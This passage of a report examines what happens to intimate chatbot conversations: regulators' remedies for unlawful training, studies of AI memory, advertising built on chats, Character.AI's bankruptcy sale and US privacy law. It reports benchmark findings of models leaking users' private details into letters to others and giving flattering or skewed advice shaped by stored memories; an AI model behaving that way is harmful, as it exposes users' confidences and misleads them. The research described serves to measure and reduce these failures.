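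If the company never had a valid legal basis for the training, however, *Opinion 28/2024* sets out what regulators can do. They can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. They should consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the infringement, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

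The EDPB then considers what happens when someone goes on using the model:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, the regulator must judge the effect of the unlawful training case by case. A company relying on legitimate interest would have to count that illegality against itself.
- If another company runs such a model, it should first have made an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. It could hardly plead ignorance if a court or regulator had already found an infringement.
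- If the developer has made the model genuinely anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier illegality shouldn't affect its later use.

The last of these is uncomfortable because a company could train on confidences without permission, show that nobody can extract them, and keep the improved model. The EDPB says regulators can still punish the original training, which gives them a reason to impose fines of more than 15 cents per person.

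The opinion leaves it uncertain whether regulators will order models deleted. According to IAPP, it contains "may" or "might" 161 times, and national authorities will probably apply it differently. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* also notes that erasure can be technically complex once a model has learned from the data. But there is some precedent for deleting models. King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission has required three companies to delete personal data and the algorithms they trained on it, though none was a large chatbot developer.

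### The developers' case for real conversations

Developers have a serious reason to want these conversations. Anthropic argues that training on real chats will help its systems detect harmful content better and flag fewer harmless conversations. Microsoft says a wider variety of conversations helps Copilot serve people with different languages and cultural references.

The argument is probably stronger for emotional conversations than for most others. A researcher who invents a suicidal user may write "I want to die", while a real person might spend an hour talking about work and then ask who would look after the dog. A model trained only on the first kind of message could miss the second. It could also respond to ordinary grief with a list of emergency numbers. Ruth might be glad if her conversation helped a chatbot answer another woman more kindly.

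This is a good reason to ask Ruth, but it doesn't justify assuming that she agrees. Zaman and Hoque asked for intimate chat histories for their audit of ChatGPT's memory, and more than a thousand people donated theirs. Those donors were online workers, though, and a company that relied on volunteers would hear less from people who are private or ashamed, whose messages are possibly the hardest to interpret. A safety system trained without their messages might serve them worse. A company could reduce this problem by using the conversations it does obtain specifically to recognise danger and test replies.

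The safety argument also justifies only training meant to improve safety. Developers can use the same conversation to train a companion to notice despair or to keep a lonely person talking. A user who turns on a switch labelled "improve the model" permits both uses, even if they would gladly allow the first but strongly object to the second.

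## What happens when intimate memories shape later answers and adverts?

Unlike training, memory can help Ruth herself, because it spares her from having to describe her miscarriage again. But the same stored note can turn up in a letter to her landlord, skew advice about her job or help a company choose an advert.

### What people gain from being remembered

It is easier to explain a complicated or painful history once than every week. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had cut back on using them. Eight reported more than one kind of disability. Seven of the 12 were glad when an assistant carried information about their disability or body into later chats. "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see," said one, who was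 about to start paying for it.

For users of companion apps, memory also makes the relationship feel continuous. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people who used AI companions or virtual characters, and focused on memory with eight of them. One praised a companion that asked whether the jasmine they had prepared together last time had dried yet, without announcing that it remembered.

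An AI companion may need little memory to keep people satisfied. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) had 40 paid participants talk to "Luke", an AI diary companion, for four months. In each of 1,872 sessions, the software randomly gave Luke one of seven memory set-ups. The most basic was a summary of earlier conversations. The other six added the most important 10%, the most important 50% or all of the user's earlier messages, either by inserting them directly or by searching them for relevant passages.

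The model correctly answered 19.7% of direct questions about past conversations when it had only the summary, and 70.1% when it had the full history. Users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7, and their ratings barely differed between set-ups. Each set-up's average was less than 0.06 standard deviations from the summary's, measured against each user's own ratings. This comparison used 1,270 sessions from 29 users. The researchers excluded another 11 users, most of whom had given nearly the same rating every time.

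The experiment weakens the case for keeping everything, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to memory, because every set-up included the summary. After each session, the model wrote a new summary from the old one and the latest conversation, so the basic version of Luke could in principle have worked without older transcripts. The participants were mostly women keeping a diary in short sessions, and people who use a companion for hours a day might notice the difference more.

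Memory seemed to matter when users referred to something from an earlier conversation or tested whether Luke remembered it. In the 48 rated sessions where this happened, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered. This is a correlation among 16 people, but it fits what the interviewees said. Storing more didn't produce more of these replies. Even when given the full history, the model mentioned only 7.9% of the relevant facts in conversation, although it could state 78.8% of them when asked directly.

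### Private details in messages to other people

People increasingly ask assistants to write to others for them, and the model may include a remembered detail that the recipient shouldn't see. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *CIMemories*, using Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each and gave a model all of one person's details as memories. They then asked it to write messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to an emergency room.

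Some of the messages would be mortifying to send. One negotiating a lease with a landlord mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. Another, to a college's financial aid office, included the date on which a student's blood pressure medication had increased.

| Model | Private details revealed at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
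| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column is a worst-case measure. A detail counts as revealed if, over five attempts at each task, the model disclosed it even once in a task where it didn't belong. If the chance of disclosing a detail is *p* each time, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A detail with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosure per attempt would therefore have an 18% chance of being disclosed over 40 tasks with five attempts each. The risk comes mainly from long use, which memory encourages. For GPT-5, the share of details revealed was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt each, and 25.1% after 40 tasks with five attempts each.

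The researchers also used GPT-5, one of the models under test, to label which details were private. It simulated three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the details on which all three agreed, leaving out an average of nearly 40% for each task. The scores therefore cover only clear breaches, as judged by GPT-5. All the models are now at least a year old.

Telling GPT-5 to share only what was strictly necessary reduced the breaches but also made it omit more of the necessary details. Further training can make breaches more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the same test, describes how a model tuned to be helpful may bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

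### Advice bent by an old disclosure

Memories can also distort answers that only the user sees. One of Taheri's participants told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it recommends a glass of water in the evening, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. When the same person asked where to have dinner with a friend, the assistant said the suggestion didn't fit their diet, which they had discussed only with a separate nutrition persona.

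These intrusions are irritating but easy to spot. If Ruth asked whether to apply for a promotion and the assistant advised her to wait because of a note about her depression, she would find the note's influence harder to notice unless the assistant mentioned it.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make such mistakes. Each of its 500 test items combines a question with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 items, the memories include details from another part of the user's life that shouldn't affect the answer. Another 200 test for flattery, and the last 100 require a memory for a good answer, so a model can't do well by ignoring memory. For the first two types, a model answered each question three times and failed the item if another model judged any answer clearly distorted.

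Across 18 models, the median failure rate on items with irrelevant memories was 53%. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of these items and a version of Qwen3 failed 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 did well at both tasks, failing 18% of these items and 2% of those that needed a memory. Models failed most often, about 61% of the time, when someone whose memories concerned education and formative experiences asked a health question. Models also applied the user's characteristics to other people the user asked about.

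The researchers generated the items with a search program that favoured combinations likely to make models fail, so these rates don't measure how often memory distorts everyday answers. When they shuffled the memories between questions, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original rate.

Hiding irrelevant memories from the model can also hide ones it needs. A strict filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the question cut failures from irrelevant memories from 50% to 0%, but raised failures on questions that needed a memory from 20% to 97%.

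### Flattery fed by stored beliefs

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a fault known as sycophancy. Memory can make this worse by supplying beliefs the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. Suppose Ruth said on that first night that she had caused the miscarriage by working too hard, and the software stored this as her belief. Months later she asks what usually causes miscarriages. The answer shouldn't depend on her belief, but the note may lead the model to give overwork more weight than it deserves.

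In PersistBench, the median failure rate for this kind of flattery was 97.8%. Three models failed every item, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. The questions didn't invite agreement. Models failed most often on questions about how users saw themselves or about money, though only four items concerned money. Health questions had the lowest failure rate, at 89%.

The search for difficult items probably inflates these figures too, although Pulipaka and colleagues consider the flattery items close to ordinary use. Memory was clearly part of the cause, because failures dropped substantially when the researchers removed it. If someone confides in an AI system while distressed, its later answers may keep treating what she believed then as her considered opinion.

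### A painful fact at a bad moment

A reminder can be accurate, relevant and still unwelcome. One of Guo's interviewees was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked, "are you okay?", because the user had been low two days earlier. Another described a companion that kept returning to the details of a painful experience even when the user tried to change the subject. A third didn't want the companion to remember temporary moods, and said that if it had to, "one week is enough".

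In the diary experiment, Sumida and colleagues examined 70 occasions when Luke seemed to bring up the past unprompted, and a language model judged nine of them mistimed. Eight of the nine were in sessions with usable ratings, which averaged about half a standard deviation below the user's norm. Well-timed reminders brought no measurable gain, and users took up the topic only 30% of the time. Eight sessions are too few to establish the size of the harm, but these results give a company little reason to have its companion raise painful subjects uninvited.

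Guo and colleagues tried to prevent models from using memories at the wrong time with a long instruction called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model has to check whether it is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits this use, whether it improves the reply, whether the timing is right, and whether it supports the conclusion the model would draw from it. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first.

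They tested the Reconsider instruction on 80 invented scenarios with five models. In one scenario, a user who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. Without Reconsider, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing". With it, DeepSeek offered only ideas for a relaxing evening.

Two other language models compared the replies without being told which was which. One chose Reconsider in 36.5% of the 400 pairs and the ordinary reply in 21.3%, while the other chose them in 50.8% and 28.0%. The rest were ties. Much of the improvement may have come from general advice on conversation in the same instruction. When the researchers retested two models, the full instruction led a version without the memory rules by just 6 to 8 percentage points. The approach is promising, but no companion users rated the replies, so nobody yet knows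 whether they would prefer it.

### When people accept being reminded

Taheri's participants judged a reminder mainly by its relevance to what they were doing. One also wanted the assistant to explain which earlier remark it was using and why. Relevance wasn't enough for everyone. The participant who wanted explanations didn't mind the assistant remembering skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health", and another wanted nothing medical saved.

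Eight participants discussed a control that would let users decide, message by message, what the assistant may remember, and four of them rejected it. One explained that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant: "I can't define that." This is a serious problem for consent, because Ruth has to give permission when she speaks, but whether a reminder is welcome depends on a conversation that hasn't happened yet.

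Participants also differed in whom they thought they were telling. Six found it easier to talk to an assistant than to people about their disability, mostly because it didn't judge them. Three thought more about the company storing the information and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted. Five said they would more readily accept other uses of their data if nobody could link it to them and the use served a common purpose, such as research. Advertising doesn't meet these conditions, because the company has to connect what it learned to the person who will see the advert.

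The interviews can't show how common these views are. Many participants were experienced with technology, and the interviewer, who is disabled and uses assistants daily, proposed several of the controls they discussed.

### Adverts chosen from conversations

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see. Its announcement gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees adverts for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that people could opt out only by not using Meta AI. According to MacRumors (2025), the change excluded conversations from before 16 December and did not apply in the EU or the UK at launch. In November 2026, *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that a Japanese government working group had found Meta using adults' AI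 chats for advertising.

Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show adverts, so what Ruth said about her miscarriage shouldn't affect which adverts she sees. Her complaint that Tom goes quiet might affect them, because the list doesn't include loneliness or failing relationships. Meta also uses chats to choose posts and videos, which the promise doesn't cover.

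Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, reported that Meta would also start using people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to shape its chatbot's answers. Users could turn off this personalisation, but Meta would still collect the data.

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers for adults on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the current conversation always helps determine which advert appears. Past chats and memories can too, if the user has personalisation on. Advertisers never see the conversations, but they can describe to OpenAI the kinds of conversation to which their products may be relevant.

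OpenAI gives users more ways to refuse adverts or their personalisation than Meta does. Users can turn off personalisation entirely, or just stop past chats and memories from influencing adverts. They can also avoid adverts by paying for a higher plan or accepting lower limits on the free one. Temporary chats have no adverts, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

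OpenAI does not place adverts near sensitive subjects, including health, mental health and politics. This rule covers where adverts appear, but it is unclear from the help page whether a memory of Ruth's depression could influence an advert beneath a lasagne recipe.

The evidence on Google is older and comes from outside the company. The market research firm EMARKETER, commenting on Meta's announcement, wrote that Google had not gone as far as using Gemini chat history to target adverts. The maker of the companion app Replika told the Garante in 2023 that it did not use conversations for advertising or marketing. These statements do not establish what either company does now.

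Excluding sensitive subjects also doesn't prevent every painful advert. Suppose Ruth had asked an assistant to compare prams in the spring. That conversation is about shopping, so she could see pram adverts for months. A strict ban on using her health information could even prevent the system from using it to stop those adverts.

### Messages that bring people back

When a companion app remembers that a user had a bad night, it makes sense for it to check in the next day, but its maker also has a commercial reason to send that message. Some apps do send messages first. One of Guo's interviewees had turned these off on Xingye, a Chinese companion app, so users there can refuse them, but this doesn't show whether the app uses memories to write them. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Meta makes no such promise in its announcement, and it earns more than 95% of its revenue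 from advertising, according to EMARKETER. Using people's AI chats to choose which posts they see gives them a reason to keep scrolling, even if they get no messages prompting them to return.

### What consent to a more helpful assistant covers

Ruth's consent to being remembered plausibly covers the companion asking how she is feeling and giving advice that takes her grief into account. It may also cover some clumsy reminders, since a well-meaning friend can misjudge the moment too. It no longer covers such reminders once she has asked the companion to drop the subject.

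If an assistant mentions Ruth's miscarriage in a letter to her landlord, the letter discloses it to a new person. If Ruth reads the draft and sends it, she has authorised that disclosure, provided she noticed the mention. If an assistant with access to her email sends the letter without showing her, her consent to being remembered doesn't cover the disclosure.

Flattery and skewed advice are different because nobody new receives her information. Ruth permitted this use of her memories to get better answers, but she gets worse ones. A company can't defend those answers by pointing to her permission, especially if it never told her that memory can make answers less accurate.

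Adverts need separate permission because they serve someone else's purpose. The best argument for including them is that they pay for a service many people couldn't otherwise afford. OpenAI offers a free option without adverts, which makes accepting them more of a choice, though its lower limits most affect people who talk to ChatGPT a lot and can't pay. But adverts can fund a service without using intimate memories, as OpenAI's settings show. Someone who accepts an advert under a recipe has not agreed to let her intimate memories influence which advert she sees.

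Messages that bring Ruth back to the app are the hardest case, because the same sentence can serve either purpose. If the companion asks how she is on the evening after she confided in it, she would probably welcome the question. If the company has tested which memories make lonely users reply and sends the question when she is most likely to open the app, it is using her grief to increase its traffic. She agreed only to the first kind of message, and she can't tell from the wording which kind she has received.

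## Who else can obtain the record, and what does United States law do about it?

A chatbot company can go bankrupt and sell its records, lose them to a thief, or receive a court order to hand them over. The United States has no general federal privacy law covering these events. An American in Ruth's position would rely mostly on the company's promises and her state's laws.

### Character.AI goes up for sale

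Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). An earlier search had reached 28 potential buyers and produced one unusable offer. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker blamed lawsuits and regulatory trouble for deterring bidders.

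Character.AI is selling its assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt company sell property free of most claims against it. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, but not the app or the chats, for $20 million. The winning bidder for the app, the AI models and the user data is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the episode.

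The Character.AI records cover more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). They include conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that each chat comes with the user's profile and IP address, and that the records include risk scores for users the company had flagged. A buyer would therefore receive the company's inferences about those users as well as what they typed.

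### What the chatbots promised and what the policy said

On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases in the region, objected to any sale of customer data without a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on how a sale would affect customers' privacy.

The Trustee compared the chatbots' assurances with the company's written policy. Smalley reports that one chatbot, asked whether it would share what a user said, answered, "Not without your explicit permission," and called itself "a safe, confidential space". In the policy, the company also told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," which the states quote in their objection, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. But a clause headed "Business Transfers"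 allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets.

Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the Trustee's complaint that this clause is ambiguous because it mentions disclosing data but not selling or transferring it. The complaint seems fair, since a company can let a bidder's lawyers inspect records during negotiations without giving the bidder the records permanently. Character.AI replied that its policy does permit the sale, so the law didn't require an ombudsman, though the company would accept one "under appropriate circumstances".

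Character.AI had last updated the policy on 1 July 2026, when, according to the Trustee, it was already trying to sell its assets. The Trustee asked the company to show what earlier versions said about a sale and how it had told users about the changes. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 did so under different wording and may never have seen the new text.

### How bankruptcy law treats a privacy promise

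The rule on customer data grew out of the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customers' details in 2000 after promising never to share them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sued to stop the sale, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid to have the customer list destroyed. Congress added the rule to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005.

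Section 363(b)(1) now applies when a company has told customers that it won't pass their personally identifiable information to outsiders. The company can then sell the information in one of two ways:

1. The sale is consistent with the policy.
2. An ombudsman has been appointed and the judge, after a hearing, approves the sale, having considered its conditions and found that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

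If the policy allows transfers, this rule adds no protection, so a company with a permissive policy is freer to sell than one with a strict policy, although customers may have read neither. The relevant policy is the one in force on the day the bankruptcy began. For Character.AI that is presumably the July version, which explains why the Trustee wanted to see the older ones.

Consumer protection law may also limit a company's ability to rely on a late change to its privacy policy. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply a loosened privacy policy to data that people had already supplied. If a judge found that Character.AI had done the same, the judge could treat the sale as a breach of consumer protection law. But Gateway settled, so the case is weaker authority than a court ruling.

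The definition of personally identifiable information also fits chatbots badly, because Congress was thinking of customer lists. It covers names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and other information that would lead to someone contacting or identifying the person. An account of a miscarriage is covered if it is attached to Ruth's email address, but a company could argue that it is no longer covered once the address is removed, even if her sister would recognise the story.

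### The ombudsman, the contract and the auction

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that on 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, according to Jones's list of court filings. North Carolina's attorney general says the ombudsman must report on privacy problems and propose protections before the company sells anything, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

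*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the signed contract, which offers users very little protection. Character.AI's promises about user consent and age checks expire when the sale closes, and Smirks and Pangs does not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that date. The contract also depends on a court order that transfers the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protects the buyer from claims over past conversations.

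State officials had tried to prevent this. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling user data, but the company's draft contract left out all nine, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general formally objected, arguing that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, use the chats for any purpose, and resell them.

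The company answered some of this on 2 December, after the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that Smirks and Pangs had bid more than $32 million, up from an opening $10 million, and would keep the app running. It said user data would move to the buyer so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them.

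Leaving out minors' accounts is a substantial concession, but it covers only the users the company knows are minors. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in 2025. That gave teenagers a reason to claim to be adults. Character.AI also trains its models on users' conversations, so Smirks and Pangs could receive models trained on children's chats even if it never receives the chats. Jones cites the FTC's orders to destroy such models, including orders against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and the photo app Everalbum. Jones argues that the bankruptcy court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models.

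The judge, Brendan Shannon, is due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. The conversations remain unsold until he rules, and he could approve the transfer as it stands, attach conditions or exclude some of the data.

### The comparison with 23andMe

The closest precedent is 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 after a data breach contributed to its financial problems. Phillips, who has studied the contracts of DNA-testing companies, compares their industry to the AI industry because both collect and reuse intimate data.

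| | 23andMe | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | DNA and health answers from about 15 million customers | Chats from over 21 million US accounts |
| Policy on a sale | Named bankruptcy as an occasion for transfer | Allows the company to "disclose" information |
| Ombudsman | Appointed | Appointed |
| Buyer | A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, for $305 million | Smirks and Pangs, for over $32 million |
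| Buyer's duties to customers | Keep the existing policy and honour deletion requests | None in the November contract |
| Court's decision | Approved in June 2025 | Hearing on 7–8 December 2026 |

The ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy was Neil Richards, one of the two scholars who proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold personal data. He recommended asking customers for separate consent to the sale. The court approved the sale without requiring that consent, over the objections of several states, but the buyer had agreed to keep the old privacy promises and had added some new ones. About 1.9 million customers had asked for their data to be deleted by the June after the bankruptcy filing.

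23andMe's customers got a known buyer, enforceable promises and a chance to leave, even though most never agreed to the sale. Character.AI's users would be worse off under the November contract. The company says in its announcement that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" high privacy standards, but only a contract or court order would do much to hold a buyer to that commitment if its plans changed.

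### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

Users can lose control of a record even when nobody sells it. In *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper and other publishers feared that deletion would destroy evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

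The order covered ordinary users' deleted and temporary chats, but not those of business customers on the Enterprise plan. Suppose Ruth had told ChatGPT about the miscarriage that June and deleted the chat the next morning. The chat would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have had to keep its copy because of a lawsuit about newspaper articles. One user asked to intervene in the case to object, but Wang denied the request.

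OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement that Wang approved that October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and preserve chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations from 2022 to 2024, with identifying details removed. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning in part that users had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. Restrictions on who could see the material made publication unlikely, but millions of people were never told that their conversations were in the sample.

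### Police, opposing lawyers and thieves

American police usually need a warrant to get the content of someone's messages from a technology company. They can get account details, such as a name and login times, under a lower legal standard. The main statute, the Stored Communications Act, dates from 1986, and courts have had little chance to decide how it applies when the company is the other party to the conversation. In October 2025 federal prosecutors quoted a suspect's ChatGPT prompts in their complaint about the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. A company may also contact the police without an order. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report a user whose messages showed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

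In a civil case, the simplest way to get the chats is to ask the user for them. If Ruth sued her employer for causing her severe distress, the employer's lawyers could demand whatever she had told a chatbot about her state of mind that month. She would have to produce any relevant chats she still had, and a court could penalize her for deleting them after the dispute began. If she had already deleted them, the lawyers might ask the company for them. The 1986 statute generally stops providers from giving message content to private litigants, but it may not cover chatbot companies.

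People can obtain these records without legal process, by stealing them or finding them unsecured. In September 2024 a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site for sexual and romantic companions, exposing about 1.9 million email addresses alongside descriptions of the companions people had requested. Some of these described child abuse, but others were lawful fantasies that users almost certainly didn't want linked to their names. In 2025 researchers found that the developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left about 43 million messages from more than 400,000 users on a server open to anyone with the link. The messages came with IP addresses and device identifiers instead of names, which would make blackmail harder but might not prevent it.

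Records of licensed therapy can be stolen too. A hacker stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and in 2020 patients received demands for money. Confidentiality rules let victims hold someone responsible, but the only way to reduce what a thief can take is to keep less data.

### Why a chatbot isn't a therapist in court

If Ruth had told a licensed therapist, a federal court generally couldn't make the therapist repeat what she said. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. A police officer had counselling after shooting a man, and the man's family wanted the counsellor's notes. The Court refused because people won't speak frankly in therapy if they expect a lawyer to read their words out.

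The reasoning behind the psychotherapist-patient privilege applies to much of what people tell chatbots, but the privilege itself covers only confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist during diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot isn't licensed, most companies say they don't offer treatment, and a conversation that staff may read is hard to call confidential.

A February 2026 ruling on attorney-client privilege suggests how courts will treat the last point. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer and that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties, including the government. A person can thus lose protection because of a policy they never read. Ruth would probably lose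 protection in the same way, however private the conversation felt.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with doctors and lawyers. OpenAI had an obvious interest in such protection because it was fighting the publishers' demands for chat logs at the time. The idea still has merit for people who use a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell.

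Such a privilege would be hard to define, though. If it covered everything typed into an assistant, it would hide evidence of ordinary fraud, but if it covered only emotional conversations, someone would have to read a chat to decide whether it qualified. Families who sue chatbot companies over a suicide also rely on the logs. A privilege belonging to the user could leave room for those suits, since *Jaffee* lets patients waive theirs, but one that the company could invoke would protect the wrong party. A privilege also restricts only what courts can compel, so it wouldn't by itself stop the company from training on Ruth's words or selling them with the business.

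### Health data outside the health system

The privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health plans, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors who handle data for them. It doesn't protect all health information, although Americans often assume it does. If a hospital gave Ruth a chatbot for her follow-up care, HIPAA would normally cover what she typed, but it would not cover the same words in a companion app she downloaded herself.

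The FTC fills part of this gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its most relevant case was against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that asked new customers about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. BetterHelp had promised to keep this information private. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, it then gave email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies to target adverts. It also displayed a HIPAA seal, although no government agency had reviewed its compliance.

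BetterHelp settled for $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided the case. The FTC treated the mere fact that someone had signed up for counselling as health information, and alleged that sharing such information without "affirmative express consent" was unfair whether or not the company had broken a promise. The settlement bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and requires such consent for other disclosures. In another 2023 case, the FTC fined GoodRx, a medicine discount service, $1.5 million for failing to report that it had shared users' health data without permission.

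The same argument would work well against a companion app that sold the record of Ruth's miscarriage to an advertiser, but it would be much weaker if the app had clearly disclosed its plans and obtained her express consent. The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and individuals can't sue under the statute it enforces.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain their companion chatbots. Most of its questions concerned harm to children, but it also asked how the companies use or share what they learn from conversations. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies. Such a study can lead to enforcement, but the orders don't accuse any company of breaking the law.

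### State laws on data and state laws on safety

Several states have passed laws about chatbots, but some of the best known contain almost nothing about what happens to the record.

| Law | Applies to | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 452 (2025) | Chatbots that offer, or seem to offer, mental-health therapy | Bans selling or sharing users' messages and identifiable health data, with narrow exceptions |
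| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Most businesses that hold consumers' health data, including inferences | Requires consent for uses beyond the service requested, and a signed authorisation for a sale |
| California Consumer Privacy Act (2018) | Larger businesses | Lets people delete data, refuse its sale and limit some uses of sensitive data |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | No limits on retention, training or sale |
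| New York's AI companion law (2025) | AI companions | No limits on retention, training or sale |

Utah's law comes closest to a therapist's duty. It also stops the company from using what someone typed to target adverts at them. But it covers only chatbots that their makers present, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or treat a mental-health condition. It might not cover Ruth's companion if its maker advertised friendship, and it probably would not cover a general assistant.

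SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if they might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for suicidal users, and to give minors extra protections, such as reminders to take breaks. New York's law also requires reminders and a procedure for users at risk. These rules may save lives, but they can also require a company to examine conversations for signs of danger, and they don't specify how long it may keep what it finds.

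Even the stronger data laws allow a company's buyer to acquire its data. Washington's law doesn't count the transfer of health data in a bankruptcy or merger as a sale, provided the transaction complies with the rest of the law. California has a similar exception and requires the new owner to give notice before using the data in a materially different way. Both laws accept a change of owner if the old protections continue, which is why the attorneys general object so strongly to a contract without those protections.

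### Can agreement at sign-up cover a buyer or a court?

The best argument for letting the records pass to a new owner is that some users want them to. If Character.AI closed, people would lose characters they have talked to for years. A person who accepted an app's terms also plausibly accepted that the app might change owners. On that view, the change is like a retiring doctor passing the practice to a colleague.

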